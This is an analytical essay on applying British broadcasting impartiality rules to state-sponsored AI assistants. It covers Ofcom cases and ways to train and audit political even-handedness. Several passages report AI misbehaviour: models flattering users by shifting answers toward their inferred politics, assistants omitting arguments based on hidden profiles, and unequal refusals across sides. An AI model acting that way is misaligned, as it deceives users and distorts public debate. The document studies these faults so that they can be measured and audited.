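Broadcasters must report all news with due accuracy and due impartiality. The impartiality rules cover other programmes only when they deal with political or industrial controversy or with current public policy. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) defines a controversy as an issue that politicians, industry or the media are debating. Public policy includes anything a government is discussing or has decided, even if nobody objects. A passing reference to politics does not trigger the rules.

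To decide how much impartiality is "due", Ofcom considers the subject, the kind of programme, the type of channel, what the audience is likely to expect, and how clearly the broadcaster has signalled the content. A programme may be highly critical of a government and need not include every argument, but a presenter may not bring up opposing views just to dismiss them. If an opponent declines to appear, the broadcaster has to present the opponent's view another way, such as by summarising it or putting it to the guests as questions.

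The Act also bars the provider of a service from broadcasting its own opinions on these matters. Ofcom applies this to the licence holder, its officers and anyone with editorial responsibility. Presenters outside the news may give their opinions if the programme or series adequately represents other views. Section 320 of the Act, reproduced in Ofcom's *Appendix 1* (2017), makes one exception for providers' views on the provision of programme services, which lets a broadcaster argue about broadcasting policy. Rules for assistants should omit this exception, because it would let an AI company's product argue against regulating AI companies.

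A broadcaster can achieve balance over a series of programmes instead of within each one. The programmes must be editorially linked, deal with the same or related issues within an appropriate period, and be aimed at a similar audience. Ofcom says, for example, that a single programme at 3 am would be most unlikely to balance one at 8 pm. The test is stricter for major matters, which are usually those of national importance. On these, the broadcaster must include an appropriately wide range of significant views, and give them due weight, in each programme or in "clearly linked and timely programmes". The rule for local radio is looser. A station must avoid giving undue prominence to particular people's views in its programmes on an issue, taken as a whole.

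The High Court applied the stricter test on 4 December 2026. In February 2024, GB News, a channel that employs prominent politicians as presenters, had broadcast an hour-long programme in which a studio audience questioned Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, live. Ofcom found that Sunak had a "mostly uncontested platform" in the period before a general election, and fined the channel £100,000. GB News replied that it had planned a series with other party leaders, but that Labour put its participation on hold when Ofcom announced an investigation. The judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, said "There was no plan B" (RadioToday, *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine*, 2026). She dismissed the challenge to Ofcom's finding and refused permission to challenge the fine (Crane, *Anya Proops KC, Christopher Knight KC, David Glen and Raphael Hogarth*, 2026). GB News is considering an appeal.

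The balance must also come from the same provider. In an earlier case, the Russian state broadcaster RT argued that British viewers already knew their own government's position from other media. The court rejected this, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, because the Act requires impartiality "on the part of the person providing the service". Ofcom's new chair, Ian Cheshire, seemed to take a different view in October 2026, when he told MPs that he would encourage two critics of GB News to set up a left-wing version of it. Steven Barnett, who advises Parliament on broadcasting, cited this exchange in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality* (2026) to argue that Ofcom misunderstands the law. The RT ruling supports him, since a left-wing channel would not make GB News impartial. Likewise, the operator of a slanted assistant could not defend it under these rules by pointing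 out that people can use other assistants.

Elections bring further restrictions. Under Ofcom's *Section six*, candidates may not present programmes of any kind during the election period. Broadcasters must stop discussing and analysing election issues when polling stations open, and may not publish opinion polls that day until voting ends. However, the BBC may leave older programmes available on demand, even on polling day.

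### The 2025 ruling on politicians who present news

The code allows politicians to act as newsreaders, interviewers or reporters in news programmes only in exceptional circumstances. Jacob Rees-Mogg hosted a current affairs programme on GB News while a Conservative MP. In one edition he read out the verdict in a civil case against Donald Trump, and in another he interviewed a correspondent about killings in Nottingham. Ofcom found that both editions broke the rule on politicians and the general duty of impartiality in news.

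Collins Rice quashed both decisions on 28 February 2025. She held that a programme could not be both news and current affairs, so the rule on politicians did not apply to Rees-Mogg's programme. The general duty did apply to the news items within it. But Ofcom had to assess the whole context, and a politician's presence was only one relevant factor, as Wilkins (2025) explains in *[GB] High Court overturns Ofcom's decisions on breach of due impartiality rules*. In March Ofcom withdrew three other breach decisions against the channel.

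Ofcom then proposed to bar politicians from presenting news in any type of programme. Broadcasters largely opposed the change, and many respondents feared that it would in effect ban politicians from presenting anything. On 20 October 2025 Ofcom (2025) kept the old wording and revised its guidance instead. Ofcom is now likely to consider an MP's status, the subject and the MP's position on it when judging news in a current affairs programme. It also defined exceptional circumstances as ones the broadcaster could not control or foresee. *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that a year later the government said it was "exploring what action to take" about MPs who work as presenters.

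The distinction between news and current affairs would be even harder to draw for an assistant, since one reply can report an event, explain it and give advice. The judge's other point is easier to apply. If a ministry funded an assistant, that would be relevant to whether the assistant's answer about the ministry was fair, but a regulator would still have to examine the answer.

### False balance and the BBC's climate coverage

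False balance means giving a fringe view the same standing as a well-established one. The BBC has a charter duty to provide impartial output, and for years some of its producers tried to meet it by inviting a guest from each side, even on scientific questions. The BBC Trust, then its governing body, asked the geneticist Steve Jones to review its science coverage. In 2011 Jones judged most of the coverage good but found that the BBC applied its impartiality guidelines too rigidly and so gave marginal opinions too much attention. Climate change was a leading example. A debate between one climate scientist and one sceptic can suggest to viewers that scientists are evenly divided, even if both guests get a fair hearing.

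After the review, the BBC still put climate sceptics on air for balance. In 2014 a BBC radio programme set Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor and a climate sceptic, against a climate scientist, and the BBC's own complaints unit upheld a complaint. In 2017 Lawson falsely told the same programme that global temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous decade, and the interviewer did not challenge him. Ofcom found a breach in 2018, and that year the BBC's head of news told staff that they did not need a denier to balance the debate. The rule required only "due" impartiality, which already allowed producers to leave the sceptics out, so better wording would probably not have helped much. The BBC needed people who could judge the evidence and were willing to rely on that judgement.

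Ofcom's guidance now allows broadcasters, in some cases, to leave out a view that contradicts established fact, and Ofcom gives the science of human-caused warming as an example of a broadly settled issue. When deciding whether an issue is settled, Ofcom may consider whether established political parties dispute it. That makes sense for questions of policy, but it lets a party help make a fact controversial by denying it. A governing party that sponsored an assistant might be tempted to do so.

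Treating an issue as settled can also exempt programmes that deny the settled view from impartiality rules. In 2007 Channel 4 broadcast *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a film that denied human-caused warming. Ofcom decided that the science was no longer a matter of political controversy, so the special impartiality rules did not require the film to include the mainstream scientific view. Ofcom found only one breach of those rules, in a section on policy towards developing countries. The code's duty of due accuracy did not apply to the film because it covers only news. An assistant would therefore need a duty of accuracy for everything it presents as fact, alongside any duty of impartiality.

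### Where a conversation differs from a programme

The radio phone-in is the closest broadcasting equivalent to an assistant, because callers help to choose the subject. Presenters must encourage other views, and if no caller offers one, the broadcaster has to supply it. But phone-in listeners hear the other callers, whereas an assistant's user sees only their own conversation.

#### No series to balance across

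An operator could not rely on its answers balancing out over millions of conversations, because people who get one side need a realistic chance of getting the other, as Ofcom's example of the 3 am programme shows. If an assistant argued for a higher pension age in half its conversations and against it in the other half, it might pass something like the test for local radio, yet every user would have received a one-sided answer.

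Balance therefore has to come within the conversation, and preferably within the answer. Letting users ask for the opposing case isn't enough, because many won't. Similarly, GB News lost in December because the programmes that were supposed to provide balance never followed.

Parliament has already adapted the duty to services without a schedule. A section added to the Communications Act 2003 covers "Tier 1" services, a category meant for large on-demand providers. It keeps both due impartiality and the ban on expressing the provider's own views, but leaves Ofcom to set out in its code how a service can comply. A regulator of assistants could take the same approach, but its job would be harder because an assistant can give each user a different answer, while everyone who selects an on-demand programme sees the same one.

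#### The user sets the question

Broadcasters choose their own questions, and a regulator can criticize them for a loaded one. An assistant has to respond to whatever the user types, such as "Why is the government robbing pensioners?" If it accepts the premise, it takes a side, but if it lectures the user about the wording, it may seem to defend the government. A fair reply would probably explain what the policy changes and why critics consider it unjust, then give the government's reasons.

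A request for one-sided advocacy is harder to fit into the rules. A broadcaster must label a "personal view" programme at the start, and still has to represent other views in the programme or series. An assistant that had to add a rebuttal to every speech it wrote would be of little use to a student preparing for a debate.

The ban on the provider's own views offers a better way to draw the line. The opinion in a speech that a user commissions belongs to the user, but the provider should be responsible for any opinion the assistant volunteers, because the provider's fine-tuning and system prompt helped produce it. The freedom Ofcom gives presenters doesn't transfer well to an assistant, which has no named presenter whose opinions people can separate from the provider's.

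#### Memory and personalisation

Ofcom takes the audience's expectations into account, which is reasonable when a whole audience watches the same programme. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could know that one user belongs to a trade union and another owns a business. If each expects agreement, a standard based on expectations would allow the assistant to flatter both. Regulators should judge the assistant by what the public can expect of the service, not by what each user wants to hear.

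Some personalisation is harmless. A bricklayer who asks about the pension age may reasonably get more detail on physically demanding jobs, as long as the main arguments on each side remain. Personalisation becomes dangerous when an assistant leaves out arguments because of what it has inferred about a person's politics. The Communications Act requires standards against broadcasting techniques that influence people without making them fully aware of it. Parliament was presumably thinking of subliminal images, but users would be equally unaware of an omission based on a hidden profile.

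An assistant with memory could also achieve balance over a series of conversations, by giving one side of an issue one week and the other side the next. But the operator would have to keep a record of each person's political conversations, and few people would want a state-sponsored service to do that.

#### Silence can favour a side

An assistant's refusal to discuss a topic can favour one side, depending on what it will still discuss. If a state-sponsored assistant explains the government's pension plan as official information but declines to discuss objections, users get only the government's case. Even a refusal to discuss any party's record tends to help the party in office when its own record is poor. Applying a rule on refusals would therefore require comparing the topics an assistant declines with the related ones it will discuss.

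### Four candidate standards

In a hypothetical election, the governing party wants to raise the pension age from 66 to 68, and the main opposition party wants to keep it at 66. Five days before the vote, someone asks a state-sponsored assistant whether the pension age should rise, and then asks for a speech against raising it. Four standards would lead to quite different replies.

#### Equal treatment of mirrored requests

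This standard compares an assistant's reply to a request with its reply to the same request with the sides reversed. The content will differ, but the assistant should be equally willing to help, show similar care and use similar caveats. Developers already use such pairs to score their models.

For the pension question, a tester could ask both "Should the pension age rise?" and "Should the pension age stay at 66?" The assistant passes if the substance of its answer is the same both times, and fails if it agrees with whatever the wording suggests. For the speech, the tester would also request a speech in favour of the rise. The assistant fails if one speech is vivid and the other dull, or if only one carries a warning.

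The standard suits advocacy because nobody has to decide which side is right. But an assistant could pass by refusing both requests or by writing two equally dishonest speeches. The standard can also reproduce false balance if testers apply it to settled facts, for example by demanding equally confident articles for and against human-caused warming. Many disputes also have more than two sides. Keeping the pension age at 66 but cutting the pension, for example, is a position with no obvious opposite. Testers should also compare accuracy, since in Lin and colleagues' election experiments the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

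#### Answers that all sides rate as fair

Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposed a standard called "maximum equal approval" in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). Researchers would show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their view alongside other views. Of the answers with the same approval rate on every side, the best is the one with the highest rate.

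Under maximum equal approval, an answer may persuade people, as long as people on each side accept its account of their position. Stray rejected two simpler standards. Training a model never to change anyone's mind might lead it to hide good arguments or even lie. If it only had to state facts, it could still mislead by leaving some out.

Suppose supporters and opponents of the higher pension age rate four drafts. These figures are invented to show how the rule works.

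| Draft answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the rise | 80% | 30% |
| Gives a short summary of each case | 55% | 55% |
| Declines to discuss the matter | 20% | 20% |
| Gives both cases in detail | 70% | 62% |

Strict equality would mean choosing the short summary, although both sides prefer the detailed answer. A regulator could avoid this by looking at each draft's approval rate on the side that likes it less, and choosing the draft with the highest such rate. Here that is the detailed answer, at 62 per cent. This would depart slightly from Stray's definition but keep its purpose.

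Somebody also has to decide who the sides are, and it should not be the sponsoring ministry. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that affect many people, and would give small groups the same standing as large ones. On pensions, the sides could be party supporters, age groups, or manual and office workers, and each way of dividing people might lead to a different answer.

People may also be poor judges of the answers. On heated subjects, partisans tend to see even careful coverage as hostile, and Stray accepts that the best achievable approval rate could be as low as 20 per cent. He expects well-rated answers to be rigorous too if the participants value accuracy. But participants in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could barely tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones, which gives some reason to doubt this. The answers would still need a separate fact-check.

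Maximum equal approval is a suitable standard for answering the user's question but not for writing the speech, which is meant to argue one side. Supporters of a higher pension age would rightly say that a speech against it does not fairly include their view.

#### Answers that follow expert consensus

Under this standard, the assistant would report what specialists broadly agree on and where they disagree, which is the most direct protection against false balance. On pensions, it could explain that a higher pension age usually saves public money and keeps some people in work for longer, but is harder for people in poor health to manage. It could also give official estimates of the saving and explain how uncertain they are.

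Whether the pension age should rise still depends on how to divide the cost fairly between workers, taxpayers and pensioners, and economists have no special authority on fairness. If an assistant turned a common view among economists into a recommendation, it would present a value judgement as expertise. A government could also exploit the standard by treating its own advisory panel's view as the consensus.

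Expert consensus can limit the speech's factual claims without weakening its argument. The assistant could write that the rise is unjust to people who began manual work at 16, and support this with evidence on differences in life expectancy. It should not invent a figure for how many of them will die before they can claim.

#### Refusal on contested matters

Google took this approach in 2024, when its chatbot Gemini declined many questions about elections and suggested Google Search instead. Under a strict version, the assistant would refuse both pension requests. Refusing is cheap, easy to test and unlikely to produce an embarrassing quotation during a campaign.

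Refusing to discuss contested topics would deny people help when they most need to compare the parties. People who pay for another assistant could ask it instead, but those who rely on the free public service could not. Operators would also have to define "contested". A broad definition would exclude much of what people want to know about taxes and benefits, and a narrow one would leave operators with most of the difficult decisions. Copying broadcasters' polling-day silence would likewise deny help to people who are still deciding that morning.

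It makes more sense for an assistant to refuse to give a recommendation than to refuse to discuss a whole subject. It can decline to say which party deserves a vote, or whether the pension age should rise, and still explain the choice. Declining in this way is close to Ofcom's ban on providers expressing their own views.

#### The pension requests under a combined standard

No single standard handles both requests well, but the standards can be combined. Factual claims in both replies should follow expert consensus. The answer to the question should aim for high approval on every side, and the speech should be tested by requesting one for the opposing side and comparing the two. The assistant should decline only to give its own verdict.

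The assistant would then answer the question by giving the current pension age, each party's position and the likely saving. It would set out the strongest reasons for and against the rise and mention the main alternatives, such as higher taxes or smaller pensions, without recommending any of them. It would write the speech as persuasively as one for the other side, without false claims. It could add a line saying that the speech is one-sided and offer to write the opposing one, provided that it did the same for people who ask for a speech in favour.

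## Can an assistant's impartiality be trained and measured?

Developers can train a model towards a written standard of fairness, and testers can detect a large bias in its answers. Small biases are much harder to detect, and no single score covers everything due impartiality requires. Test results are also weak evidence about an assistant once its operator has changed it.

### How the Swiss AI Charter shaped Apertus

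Apertus, the publicly funded Swiss model, is a good case for studying how impartiality is trained, because its developers published their standard along with the data and code. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate fine-tuning process for controversial questions. The ratings developers normally use reward correct and helpful answers, but generally don't account for the values of a particular population.

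The team started from values it found in Switzerland's constitution and political traditions, including neutrality, consensus-building, federalism, multilingualism and respect for cultural diversity. It turned them into a charter of 11 articles, each with three to nine numbered clauses. Most articles cover general matters such as accuracy, safety and honesty about being an AI. Article 7, on collective decision-making, comes closest to due impartiality. It requires the AI to present information neutrally, keep facts apart from advocacy and treat different viewpoints fairly.

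Article 7 also includes positions on some political questions. Under it, the AI should prefer local and decentralised solutions and encourage careful steps over "abrupt or radical shifts". Many Swiss people would agree, but parties that want radical change or more power for the federal government would not. In 2014, for example, Swiss voters rejected a plan to replace competing health insurers with a single public one. An assistant that applied Article 7 literally might have described that plan less favourably than the existing system. A charter for a state-sponsored assistant should include rules on how to present a dispute and leave out preferences about how it should end.

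#### What the survey measured

The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, recruited through the online platform Prolific and a university laboratory, and counted only those who passed an attention check. Respondents read each article in full and said how far chatbots should follow it. On average, 97.3 per cent of those who took a position agreed. With neutral and unsure respondents included in the total, agreement was about 91 per cent.

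But few people would object to a chatbot that uses verified facts and treats viewpoints fairly. Disagreement usually starts when people apply such a principle to a particular answer, and the survey did not cover answers. The sample was also small, and neither recruitment method guarantees that it represents the country. The result is reasonable evidence that Swiss residents find the principles acceptable, but not that Apertus follows them.

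#### How a model applied the charter

The team first used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to separate controversial prompts from ordinary ones. When the team compared candidate classifiers with 800 labels from volunteers, the best was 73 per cent accurate. The volunteers themselves agreed unanimously on only 52 per cent of the items. After adding prompts from two other collections, the team had 72,698 controversial prompts and 380,537 others. Any controversial prompt that the classifier missed went through the ordinary process, which did not use the charter for scoring.

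Five existing models then answered the controversial prompts. Their system prompts had them answer as various invented people, or as a character based on the charter, which produced a range of views and styles. The partly trained Apertus wrote ten more answers to each prompt.

Qwen3-32B also acted as the judge. For each answer, it received the whole charter, the question and the answer, with an instruction to give a score from 1 to 9 and no explanation. The software averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, so 60 per cent on a 7 and 40 per cent on an 8 would give 7.4. The judge then compared the five best answers in pairs to rank them.

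The last step was to adjust Apertus. The training method ranked each answer against ten answers from Apertus to the same prompt. An answer that scored at least as well as nine of the ten received a reward of 0.9. Training made high-reward answers more likely and low-reward ones less likely, while limiting how much the model could differ from its starting version.

To check the judge, the team had a model make good answers progressively worse and tested whether the scores fell. This is a useful check on general quality, but it may not show whether the judge detects partisanship, since a partisan answer can be well written and accurate. The same Qwen model also classified the prompts, wrote some of the answers and produced the degraded answers for the check, so any kind of slant it fails to detect could be missed at every stage. Training therefore depended on a Chinese company's model for its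 interpretation of the Swiss charter. Swiss raters with different politics could check a sample of the scores, and outsiders could repeat the process with another judge because the materials are public.

### Turning editors' judgement into instructions

A government that rents a model usually can't retrain it this way, but it can still write the model's instructions. Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial Alignment*, worked with a Nordic online encyclopedia whose chatbot answers from its articles. They wanted the chatbot to follow the standards of the encyclopedia's editors, who could not review each answer before a user saw it.

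Editors often recognise a bad sentence more easily than they can state the rule it breaks. A first workshop, in late 2025, produced general wishes about reliability and tone that were too vague to put into software. For the second, in spring 2026, the researchers gave four senior editors 20 real exchanges with a prototype, and each editor corrected three of them. The group turned the corrections into draft rules. It then edited four answers the researchers had designed to provoke objections, including one full of emojis. The group had to justify each change with a draft rule, or revise the rules if none supported it.

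The editors ended up with five values and twelve rules. One rule requires the chatbot to avoid normative or emotional judgements, and another requires it to signal how it has interpreted the question. Some of the editors' objections concerned omissions. One editor criticised an answer about a form of neurodivergence for leaving out context that would have countered a common prejudice. Nothing in the answer was untrue, so an automated fact-checker would probably have passed it.

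The developers applied the standard mainly through the model's instructions and source material, and by restricting the form of its answers. Replies now begin with a third-person summary, followed by more detail. Enni and colleagues describe this change but do not report how often the chatbot's replies follow the twelve rules, so the case is better evidence about how to write a standard than about whether a model will follow it.

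A state-sponsored assistant could use the same method with editors from a public broadcaster, who have long experience of deciding which views a report needs. But the encyclopedia's management owns the project and can override the standard without the editors' consent. Enni and colleagues acknowledge that the editors could influence the standard but had no power over it, and suggest that only a formal editorial process should be able to change it. Without that protection, a ministry could invite respected editors to write the rules and later quietly drop the inconvenient ones.

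### Comparing answers to mirrored requests

Mirrored-prompt tests check for equal treatment by sending a model similar requests from opposing sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with tasks including essays, analysis and funny stories. In a pair, one prompt might request help arguing for the Democrats' health policy and the other for the Republicans'.

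Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, graded whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would fail. The model separately recorded refusals and whether the answers acknowledged opposing views. The even-handedness scores were 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 95 and 94 for two Claude models, 89 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4.

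The differences among the top four mean little, as Anthropic itself acknowledged. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same pairs, it disagreed with Claude on 8 per cent of them, which is more than the gap between any of those four models' scores. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85 per cent of the time. Conditions also differed, because Claude, Grok and Llama had their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Llama's much lower score is harder to dismiss, although graders disagreed most about Llama. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. An auditor's grading rules should therefore state whether a polite non-answer counts as a refusal.

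Scores have risen since then. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95 and 96 per cent for the models it offered in April. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent without a system prompt, against 94.9 for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. The gain came from more equal treatment of requests to write funny political stories and to try to persuade the user. This is good evidence that developers can reduce the kinds of bias the test covers. But Anthropic published the prompts for others to use, so any developer can also train a model to do well on them. An official auditor would need some prompts that operators have never seen.

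Recent studies have used mirrored requests outside American politics. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied a similar procedure to 11 models in several languages, with 12,318 graded pairs, and found that a model's political neutrality changes with the language of the prompt. A Swiss or Maltese assistant could therefore pass the test in English and fail it in a national language. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested how models treat countries in conflict with each other. Two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models rejected a scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3 and 14.2 per cent of pairs, compared with at most 2.8 per cent for the other models. When the researchers excluded pairs with refusals or rejected premises, the two models' measured bias fell substantially. Much of the unequal treatment was therefore in whether the models engaged with the request at all, which a test that graded only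 completed answers would have missed.

### Scoring each answer for signs of bias

A mirrored test can miss a fault that affects both sides equally, such as a tendency to agree with everybody. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades each answer separately. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative.

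GPT-5 Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, looked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side without being asked to, and refusing without good reason. It then gave an overall score from 0 to 1, where 0 meant no bias. GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent better than OpenAI's earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. All the models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones. The bias that appeared was usually personal opinion, one-sided coverage or amplified emotion.

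Several of these faults match duties in the British broadcasting rules, especially the ban on providers' own opinions. An auditor could use the same design to check whether the reply to the pension question keeps its substance when the user asks angrily. However, OpenAI left out web search, wrote the questions for American English, and took many of the topics from US party platforms.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. The total includes responses with no political content, such as recipes and computer code. If, for example, one response in a hundred were political, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 1 per cent of the political ones. Auditors should therefore ask for the rate among political responses.

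### Asking people of different parties

OpenAI and Anthropic used their own models to grade their products. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public instead. In their study, 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, making 180,126 judgements. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. The agreement matters because partisans tend to see coverage as hostile to their own side, and that tendency would not lead Democrats to find a slant in their favour.

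The result varied a good deal by topic. Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Hall works, reports that users saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, so a sponsor can make its assistant seem less slanted even if it controls only the system prompt.

This method is close to Stray's "maximum equal approval", but Westwood and colleagues asked raters which way an answer leaned, not whether it fairly included their own view. An answer that omitted both sides' best arguments might therefore seem neutral. An auditor could use public ratings to check tone and balance, but specialists would still have to check the facts.

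### Testing news answers and their sources

An assistant that answers questions about current events depends heavily on retrieval, which the tests above mostly leave out. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC examined it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They checked about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

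They found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Thirty-one per cent had serious sourcing problems, such as a missing citation or one that did not support the claim, and 20 per cent contained major inaccuracies, such as outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. In an earlier, smaller test that the BBC ran alone and published in February 2025, 51 per cent of answers had significant problems.

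The broadcasters have a stake in these results because assistants compete with them for audiences, and their journalists knew they were judging AI answers. The answers also date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to the assistants of December 2026. The method, which checks whether each source supports the claim attached to it, remains useful. This check matters for impartiality as well as accuracy, because attributing a political party's claim to a public broadcaster makes the claim seem more authoritative than it is.

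Gemini's results also show why an auditor needs several tests. Westwood and colleagues' raters judged Google's models the most neutral, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in Anthropic's comparison, yet Gemini did worst in the broadcasters' test. The versions and settings differed, but even the same assistant could treat both sides alike and cite its sources badly.

The choice of sources can also tilt an answer, even when every citation is correct. For *AI's Got News for You* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left British think tank, put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews, Gemini and Perplexity and examined more than 2,500 links in the replies. ChatGPT cited the Guardian, a left-leaning newspaper, in 58 per cent of its answers and the right-leaning Telegraph in 4 per cent. Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini cited the BBC, Britain's most widely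 used news source.

Business arrangements probably explain part of this pattern. The Guardian has a licensing deal with OpenAI, while the BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its material. An assistant's sources can therefore tilt without anyone at the company intending to favour a party. A lopsided citation count does not prove that the answers were slanted, because an assistant may cite the Guardian for an election date or a court ruling, and no share for each newspaper is obviously correct. An auditor could treat such a count as a reason to examine the answers, and could require the operator to disclose its licensing deals and the sites the assistant can't search.

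### How many requests does an auditor need?

Suppose an auditor sends an assistant 400 independent requests from each side of a dispute. The assistant refuses 24 requests from one side (6 per cent) and 12 from the other (3 per cent). Some of this twofold difference could be due to chance, because the auditor could have chosen other requests and the model's answers vary.

The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if the auditor repeated the test with new requests. For the difference between two refusal rates, p₁ and p₂, with n requests from each side, it is:

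√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here the standard error is √[(0.06 × 0.94)/400 + (0.03 × 0.97)/400], or about 1.5 percentage points. The true difference probably lies within about two standard errors of the measured 3 points, so between almost zero and almost 6. If the assistant treated both sides alike, chance would produce a gap this large in about 4 per cent of such tests by a common calculation, and in about 6 per cent by a more cautious one. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if that figure is below 5 per cent, so the finding depends on which calculation the auditor chose and would be a weak basis for a fine.

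An auditor would be just as wrong to clear an assistant because a test of this size found no bias. If the true rates were 6 and 3 per cent, a test with 400 requests per side would miss the bias nearly half the time. The table shows roughly how many requests an auditor would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the conventional significance threshold.

| True refusal rates | Requests needed from each side |
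|---|---|
| 9% and 3% | 240 |
| 6% and 3% | 750 |
| 4% and 3% | 5,300 |

Software can easily send thousands of requests, but writing thousands of independent ones is harder. If the 400 requests are 40 questions, each worded ten ways, an assistant that refuses one wording of a question will probably refuse others. Even with a modest correlation of 0.2 between wordings, the 400 requests would provide about as much information as 143 independent ones. The standard error would rise to about 2.4 points, so a 3-point gap could easily be due to chance.

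Mirrored pairs can make the same counts far more informative. Suppose the assistant refused both requests in 12 pairs and only the first side's request in another 12. The totals are still 24 and 12, but all 12 one-sided refusals go against the same side. If the assistant were equally likely to refuse either side, that would happen about once in 2,000 tests. An auditor should therefore keep the pairs together and report how often the assistant refused only the first side's request and how often it refused only the second's.

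Testing many topics creates the opposite risk, a false alarm. If an assistant is perfectly fair on 20 unrelated topics and an auditor tests each at the 5 per cent threshold, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look biased. The auditor can guard against this by retesting suspicious topics with fresh requests before reporting bias. With a very large sample, even a trivial difference will pass the threshold, so the regulator should decide in advance how large a gap matters.

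South Korea's services would need even larger tests, because the auditor would need an adequate sample from each of a service's models. The operator would therefore have to reveal which model wrote each answer.

### What a good score can miss

#### The topics may avoid the sponsor

Anthropic's score gives every pair equal weight. If an assistant were fair on 149 of the 150 topics but always favoured the government on the remaining topic, the government's record in office, it would still score 99.3 per cent. Whoever picks the topics can therefore strongly influence the result, so the ministry should not pick them for a state-sponsored assistant. The auditor should publish results for each topic as well as the average.

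The tests should also check whether the assistant favours the government that sponsors it. An auditor could ask it for the best case for and against the government's record, or about comparable scandals in the governing and opposition parties. Scores on a left-right scale would be a poor substitute, because an assistant that always favours the party in office would seem to lean left under one government and right under the next.

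#### American disputes may not fit

Anthropic's test, like OpenAI's, concentrated on American politics. That suits much of their market, but the issues that divide American parties do not always divide parties elsewhere. In Malta, both main parties oppose legalising abortion, so an assistant that treated them equally could still leave out the people who want to legalise it. In South Korea, the main parties disagree over policy towards North Korea, which an American questionnaire would barely cover. A national auditor could use these methods but would have to write its own questions and compare the grading model's judgements with those of local people from different parties.

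#### The model may guess who is asking

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested six models with political questionnaires, changing only what the user said about themselves. On 500 survey questions that strongly divide American parties, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions when the user gave no identity. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, this share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. It changed much less when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, rising to between 85 and 93 per cent, partly because it was already high.

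When the researchers asked the models to describe the likely user behind an unmarked question, 94 per cent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. On a smaller set of questions, the models also predicted that this user wanted the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time. Telling the models that the user was an academic auditor changed the results very little, which fits with their having already assumed something similar. But a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong, so these findings do not prove that the guess caused the left-leaning answers.

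OpenAI reported what looks like the opposite asymmetry, with charged liberal questions distorting its models' answers more than charged conservative ones. Both results can be true, because OpenAI graded open-ended answers for faults such as amplified emotion, while Törnberg and Schimmel measured which survey option a model chose after learning the user's politics.

Auditors should test an assistant the way ordinary people use it. Test accounts should ask questions in everyday language, and some should have a history that suggests a political identity, a job or an age. The auditor can then compare how the assistant answers the same pension question for a trade unionist and for a business owner. Anthropic's original test graded only one answer to one short prompt, but an assistant may start with a balanced account and drift towards the user's view over the next ten messages, so auditors should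 also test longer conversations.

#### The result expires

An audit describes an assistant at the time of the test, and any later change to the system prompt, model or retrieval can affect its political answers. The tests also change. Anthropic's system card gives different scores for some older models than earlier cards did because the company had updated its evaluations. The company also warned in 2025 that results can vary between runs of the same test.

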